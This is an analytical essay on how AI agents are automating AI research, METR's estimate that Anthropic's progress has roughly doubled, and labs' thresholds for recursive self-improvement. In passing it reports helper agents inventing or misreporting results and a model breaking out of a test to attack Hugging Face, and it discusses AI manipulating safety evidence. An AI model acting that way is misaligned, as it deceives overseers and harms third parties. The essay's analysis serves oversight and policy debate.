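This disagrees with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results in the final papers. This may be partly because the researchers had told the main agent to check its helpers' work. The main agent caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported something. If this checking does help explain the difference, dishonest results may be easier to fix than poor judgement, because an agent can compare a number with a log but has nothing similar to compare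 a research direction with.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. From sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, it picked out 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. It showed other models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

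In all 129 cases, the person was known to have chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. How well a model does overall therefore depends heavily on how often researchers choose badly. If one decision in ten is bad, a model that wins 64 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others would make the better choice in about 24 of every 100 cases. It would be a very poor replacement for the researcher, but it could be a useful adviser to one who suspects that something has gone wrong.

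Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison and calls the result an "early signal". The improvement from one model to the next is probably the most reliable part of the result, since every model was tested on the same cases. But the judge was also a Claude model, and choosing a sensible next step in somebody else's project is much easier than choosing the project.

There is less evidence on the larger choice of what to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers rated the papers well for correctness and poorly for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. Experiments like that are safe, but people learn little from them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at agents that create benchmarks and found that people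 still had a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents benefit from human direction. Wen and colleagues' agents made much more progress when each began with a different, vague suggestion from the researchers. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on the same few ideas. But in the follow-up on bad behaviour, agents that started from an expert's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The suggestions in the earlier study may have helped because they were varied rather than because they were especially insightful. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and built the test, so neither shows that agents could do this higher-level work without people.

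### How far up the ladder are present models?

Current models can explain published methods, write plausible ideas and plans, and write and run the code for research experiments. They do this last kind of work less reliably in a company's production systems. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but in only 35 per cent of those that involve launching one and 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in the same data, the success rate was 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure, so even inside an AI company, agents are better at writing about the work than at doing some of it.

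Models have managed to run and revise experiments only where they had a reliable score. Without one, they keep going and don't seem to start over when they should. I don't think any published result shows a model choosing important research problems as well as a good researcher. OpenAI's staff seem to agree, since they credit people with most of the key ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian summary of their answers, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The exceptions came from pre-training, where some researchers said they had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

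How much this gap matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents could speed up most of AI research while remaining poor at choosing problems. Kirgis and colleagues think open-ended research matters for the argument about acceleration, but they say they don't know how much frontier development depends on it. They also don't rule out that agents could make a lot of progress only by improving one well-chosen score after another.

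## How much is AI speeding up AI development now?

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. By October, staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. All three figures could be right, because staff who get more done each day still have to wait for training runs, and much of the extra work may not lead to a better model.

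The last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of the question so far. This figure matters most for self-improvement because it concerns the models rather than the people making them. It is also very uncertain, and the cruder measures help show why.

### Counting code

Anthropic reports that its engineers' daily output of code was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 with the arrival of coding agents, and climbed faster in 2026. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. When code takes less effort to produce, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

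The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of how much AI speeds up development. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but engineers would be no faster if they spent as long checking that code as they would have spent writing it.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues from the eightfold rise that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic can do. He notes that others at METR disagree.

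Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instant, she could only double her output of both code and finished results, so an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. If engineers' code output really has risen eightfold, either AI has also sped up the other work or engineers now use much more code for each result.

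Economists often handle the second possibility with a formula called Cobb-Douglas, which lets a plentiful input partly replace a scarce one. If coding was half of the work, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If it was a quarter of the work, the factor is 8^0.25, or about 1.7. The formula assumes that the extra code is useful, though with diminishing returns. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one person raised the possibility that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

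### Counting experiments, tasks and discoveries

The number of experiments is closer to what matters. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But people presumably skipped the least promising ones. If a team used to run the best ten of its forty ideas and now runs all forty, it does four times as many experiments but probably doesn't make four times as many discoveries.

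OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. How much time this saves depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23 per cent of the time, checking its work and redoing the failures takes 2.8 hours per task on average, which saves little time. At 46 per cent, it takes 2.1 hours, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast.

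Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and they probably chose ones they expected an agent to manage. The success rate on all research tasks of that length could therefore be lower. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, and the rate would then understate the improvement. The rate is also an average, and it differs greatly between kinds of work, such as monitoring a training run and writing the code to serve a finished model.

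Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research. By Amdahl's law, research would go about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that share instantly and helped with nothing else. The real speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because it doesn't do its own share instantly.

Another approach is to count the results of research rather than study how the work is done. METR's *Notes* describe a study from August 2026 in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration due to language models. Anyone can check these records, but the method is less suited to AI development because companies keep their most valuable algorithms secret. An unweighted count also treats minor and major discoveries the same, and AI may make minor ones much easier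 to produce.

### What the staff believe

Anthropic's figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the figure was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

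Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, the whole development cycle might be only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the cycle 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

Programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up may not be accurate. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

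That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now very old, so the slowdown it found can't be used to estimate AI's effect today. Its lasting result is that skilled people misjudged both the size and the direction of the effect, even just after doing the work.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. Many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial likely understates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure some developers' working time. Trials like this are the best way to check people's impressions, but they work less well as AI becomes more useful because they need people who are willing to work without it.

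Careful surveys can avoid some of the polls' faults, but Anthropic's earlier staff survey had several. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

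### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment does not rely on any one of these measures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on unreleased models' scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing, code and spending on agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

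The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models were important to this result. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. For models never released to the public, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. The newer models raised the estimate to 1.9 and made it less likely that the whole effect was a single jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off leap and that progress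 otherwise continued at its old rate.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Putting benchmark results on a single scale also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9.

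METR's result also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration would be an illusion, because ordinary progress afterwards would look faster than it was.

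METR's conclusion therefore rests on judgement as well as on the index. Most of the staff on the project believed that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They had expected a clear acceleration to be hard to achieve, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

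The conclusion applies only to tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. An index made of such tasks could exaggerate progress on messier work. In a separate study from March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. But METR also says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Models are also nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so further progress hardly shows.

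### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI is speeding up AI development by about 80 per cent. This is a judgement based on weighing the possible causes of the recent acceleration, not a measurement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on an answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't a cause. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

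If both estimates are right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, and AI would account for the rest of the increase, from 1.2 to 2. If the acceleration were only 1.3 times, the same 80 per cent share would mean that AI had added about a quarter to the old rate.

When staff and compute grow steadily, a lasting doubling of the pace corresponds to a loop gain of 0.5, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. If AI caused only the increase from 1.2 to 2, the loop gain would be 0.4. Both figures are well below 1, the level at which the loop would sustain itself. But the calculation assumes that the pace has settled at its new level, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. If they keep rising, the loop gain could be much higher.

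METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting people. However, staff described "signs of life" in autonomous work, which suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck. If secure, this result would be striking, because the case against a software-driven explosion depends largely on limited compute. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

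### Is it really just compute?

The most obvious explanation for faster progress, other than AI, is that companies are spending more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the jump in scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, considers extra compute and tuning to benchmarks as possible causes. It calculates that the jump is equivalent to the length of task a model completes half the time doubling 2.86 times in two months. Starting from 12 hours, that would give 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. A larger training run could produce such a jump once without making research any faster.

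According to METR, the growth of training compute did not speed up along with the scores. Outsiders can't see the data, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He said public estimates had typically been too high, which would mean that people who attribute the models' progress to enormous training runs have relied on inaccurate figures.

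Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Running thousands of agents and testing their ideas also takes chips, and the share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents has grown very quickly. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI therefore also comes from paying for more AI, and a company that stopped buying chips might not be able to sustain that acceleration.

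### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so METR's conclusions remain uncertain even for a reader who trusts METR completely.

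METR's independence had other limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

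Anthropic replies that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that METR had complete independence and that he agrees with many of its conclusions. He thinks AI does speed up Anthropic's research, but that the size of the effect is hard to determine.

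His agreement is some reassurance, but Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want outside checks. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just under 2, and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

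The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the public statement wasn't false. But it gave readers the impression that the company was comfortably below a threshold it might already have crossed.

### How far can one extrapolate?

METR thinks the lack of visible bottlenecks creates a significant risk of even faster progress. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

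Such dates depend heavily on a short record. The acceleration began only in late 2025, and the estimate of its size depends on which models one includes and how one builds the index. The share of research that Claude leads could also rise quickly while agents take over the well-specified work, then more slowly once the remaining work is choosing problems and judging unclear results. The extrapolations assume that the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work AI already does.

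The evidence also comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. OpenAI publishes its own figures, but no outside group has published a comparable assessment of how much AI has sped up OpenAI's progress. METR's lower estimate for all developers combined could mean that either Anthropic or its index is unusual.

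## At what level of ability do AI developers say precautions must change?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy with capability thresholds for AI research and the steps the company will take when a model reaches them. All three define the thresholds by how far AI replaces or speeds up their own researchers. They disagree about how much speedup should count as reaching a threshold, and disagree even more about how to respond when a model does.

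### What the thresholds are

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework is still the foundation of its approach. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The higher threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a whole generation of improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

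Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a single threshold that models can meet in two ways. The first is that they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
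- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more compute and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. With the same figures, OpenAI's fivefold pace would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

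Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, also has two levels. Models reach the "acceleration" level when people have used them to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". They reach the "automation" level when they can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially". "Any team" could mean whichever team is easiest to replace or every team at the company, and models might meet the first standard years before the second.

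| Threshold | What counts | Compared with | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The effect of giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the time for several months | The pace of progress in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
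| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for much of it | Its own staff, or the expected and fastest past pace without much AI help | Security projects, monitoring of all critical development work, risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
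| Google DeepMind, automation | Models can do all the work of any capabilities team | Google's own teams, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case |

A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The security levels come from a RAND scale of how well a developer can protect its weights from theft.

### Who decides, and how firm the promises are

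In all three cases, the company that built the model decides whether it has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

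Anthropic has gone furthest towards outside review. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out something important, the company must show at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version. It asks for public comments within 30 days, and the reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. But this duty begins only once Anthropic itself has concluded that a model is over the threshold.

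OpenAI makes the strictest promise, since it alone says it will halt development. However, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can likewise accept weaker security than its framework recommends if other developers protect similar models at the same level. It requires a safety case for releasing a model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not for developing it further.

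Anthropic promises to delay its models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at this level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The promise doesn't cover the case in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, but doesn't commit to one. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to keeping risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but the change weakens the commitment in the situation where a company would be most tempted to continue.

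Anthropic has separate recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold. One is that developers should be able to argue that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone.

### Why the thresholds concern speed and autonomy

Knowing everything in the machine learning textbooks would not put a model over any of these thresholds. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to a severe harm that was impossible with the tools available in about 2021, and people already had the textbooks then. The companies worry about progress too fast for people to check. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks would emerge faster than its present oversight could identify them. Anthropic says that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on the other dangers in its policy, such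 as new weapons.

Suppose a company needs eight weeks to test each new model. If a model arrives every twenty weeks, the testers have twelve weeks to spare. If one arrives every four weeks, they must test two at once or test each one less, even if no model is more dangerous than expected.

Autonomy adds a different problem, because AI systems that do most of the research also produce much of the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at its threshold, including a careful look at whether the models could have manipulated the results.

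OpenAI's High level for biological weapons concerns the help a model could give a novice, so the company must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model. Its High level for self-improvement concerns the help a model could give OpenAI's own researchers, who already know the field and are supposed to use the model. That level requires only better security. Google DeepMind says the danger from outsiders is that someone with enough compute could steal such a model and use it to develop much more powerful ones.

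### Ability or pace?

Some of these thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as replace a research team, and others on how much progress has already sped up. OpenAI lists one sign of each kind for its Critical threshold, calling the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging indicator.

A company can test a model's abilities before relying on it, so a threshold based on ability should give earlier warning. But the test has to show whether the model could do the work of a research organisation, and a short test can't contain months of ambiguous work. Google DeepMind also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into people's workflows, so testing one model alone could miss much of the effect. It may also use evidence of how much it has sped up its own AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this research.

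The pace of progress reflects the combined effect of models, scaffolds, staff and chips, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible for a change in pace. It also takes several models to establish a trend, and by then the acceleration has been under way for some time. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", lets the company act on a forecast. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only once progress has sped up, although the company sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it beforehand.

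Anthropic's July revision settled a case where the two approaches give very different results. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that research without AI would advance at half the old rate, but AI doubles that rate. Progress continues at the old rate, so a threshold based on pace would not be crossed, although half of the progress now depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing its threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway growth, which Anthropic says it is. But if the slowdown had a temporary cause, such as a chip shortage, progress could suddenly double when the shortage ended. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

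### The February report and the tests that stopped working

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". It concluded that Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to automate AI research, though most of the tests that might have shown this were by then no longer informative.

In one set of internal tests, models improved machine learning code and trained small models. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. In another set, models did scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. The designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not be equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

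A low score on a test like this shows that the model can't do the job, but a high score could mean either that it can or that the test leaves out the hard parts. This test probably did leave them out, since Anthropic's staff reported that the model could not manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week, or revise its plans well when it learned something new. Still, the test could no longer rule out that the model could do the job, a problem researchers call saturation. Harder tests help for a while, but a test of month-long projects takes much longer to build and run.

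Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably make Opus 4.6 able to replace an entry-level researcher. The staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The most serious flaw in the survey of 16 people was probably that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had seen a 40 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague, the result would have looked the same, even though hardly anyone would call that risk very low.

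Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, after which four chose "unlikely" and the fifth never answered directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers can bias the results. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it would help decide whether to rule out the need for a higher level of safeguards.

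METR also objected that Anthropic had argued mainly that research was not fully automated. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but it could still go much faster. Anthropic's threshold already covered dramatic acceleration. The company did track the pace of progress and estimated, with little confidence, that it had been fairly steady for about a year. METR's later work dates the acceleration to late 2025, so Anthropic had probably missed its beginning.

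METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report that it had automated a field of science. That reason is sound, but the evidence came after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have justified the release. METR also recommended tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which it was able to examine during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

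The terms of the review limited METR's independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### From "very low" to "soon"

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", one step higher than in February. According to an article on Webull, the company said that its models did not meet the threshold but that it was less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

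How advanced the unreleased Model 2 appears depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, which he equates with about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, a general index could understate progress in the models that matter most for self-improvement. This matters because Anthropic's test for a doubled pace depends on overall capabilities.

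In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors of two dangers from recursive self-improvement. Successor models could inherit flaws that would be hard to detect or repair, and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and build safeguards.

Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. The statement refers to future models. Anthropic has not identified any current model as over the threshold, but it is still evaluating the data. The main weakness of a threshold based on pace is that a developer may not recognise an acceleration when it happens. Anthropic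 admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

It also said it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It is considering a policy change that would preserve human control over that work.

Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic commits itself to little by writing "may". But METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October makes the warning plausible. Whether a doubled pace crosses the threshold depends on the baseline. If hiring and other causes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate without AI, the threshold under Anthropic's rule is 2.4 times the old rate. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed it.

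In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the original filing as making "closing the loop" the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. If he is right, the company intends to cross its own threshold, and what matters is whether its precautions will be ready by then.

### Is OpenAI's fivefold line too high?

The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold would take effect much too late. If "several months" means six, then at five times the 2024 pace OpenAI could make two and a half years' worth of progress before the threshold applied. The essay's estimate is roughly three years, with the pace continuing to rise past five times. At four weeks per generation, which is OpenAI's own example, six months would allow about six generations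 of models. The essay gives little weight to the other sign, a superhuman research agent, because by the time one existed it would be too late to prepare.

The essay also argues that nobody could measure whether the threshold had been reached. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how many months are "several". Even for pre-training, where the data are best, the essay cites an Epoch AI estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress whose upper limit is about three times its lower limit.

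The complaint about definitions is fair, but it conflicts with the other criticism, because the twofold threshold the essay prefers is much harder to measure than a fivefold one. A fivefold acceleration would be hard to miss even with a threefold uncertainty, since a new generation would arrive every month. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it built the index, which covers both sides of a twofold threshold but stays well below a fivefold one. A lower threshold gives earlier warning, but people will argue for longer about whether a company has crossed it.

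Anthropic's twofold threshold is also less strict than it looks next to OpenAI's, because crossing it doesn't require Anthropic to stop. A company that promises to stop has a reason to set its threshold where it is sure the danger is real.

OpenAI's framework partly addresses the criticism that its precautions come too late. OpenAI says it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical by the time a model reaches High. It also says it will treat a model with extreme caution even if it only forecasts that the model will reach Critical. But High requires only security controls, and "extreme caution" could mean almost anything. A company could speed up its research three- or fourfold between the two levels without triggering any new requirement.

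The essay's strongest point is that an independent body should decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The essay suggests a halt when AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference.

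That would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, but the evaluators would need a large collection of two-month tasks, and few people could afford to build one. AI could also reach the limit sooner than the two years the essay hoped for. If Claude Mythos Preview's jump in scores was equivalent to tasks of 87 hours, as an earlier forum post calculated, two more doublings would reach two months of full-time work. That would take seven months at the essay's rate of one doubling every three and a half months. One commenter on the essay preferred to stop immediately. The reply was that a future limit is easier to accept politically.

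### How OpenAI has applied its framework

The public disputes over OpenAI's ratings in 2026 were about cybersecurity rather than self-improvement, but they show how much such wording leaves open to interpretation. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. In July, one of its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. But the definition of Critical refers to flaws of "all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and another expert suggested the model might have to exploit a more severe kind of flaw to qualify.

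On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold. It said that this and the Hugging Face attack had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training more urgent. "Cannot rule out" is a more cautious standard than "has reached". If OpenAI applied the same standard to self-improvement, the Critical threshold could take effect well before anyone had observed several months of fivefold progress.

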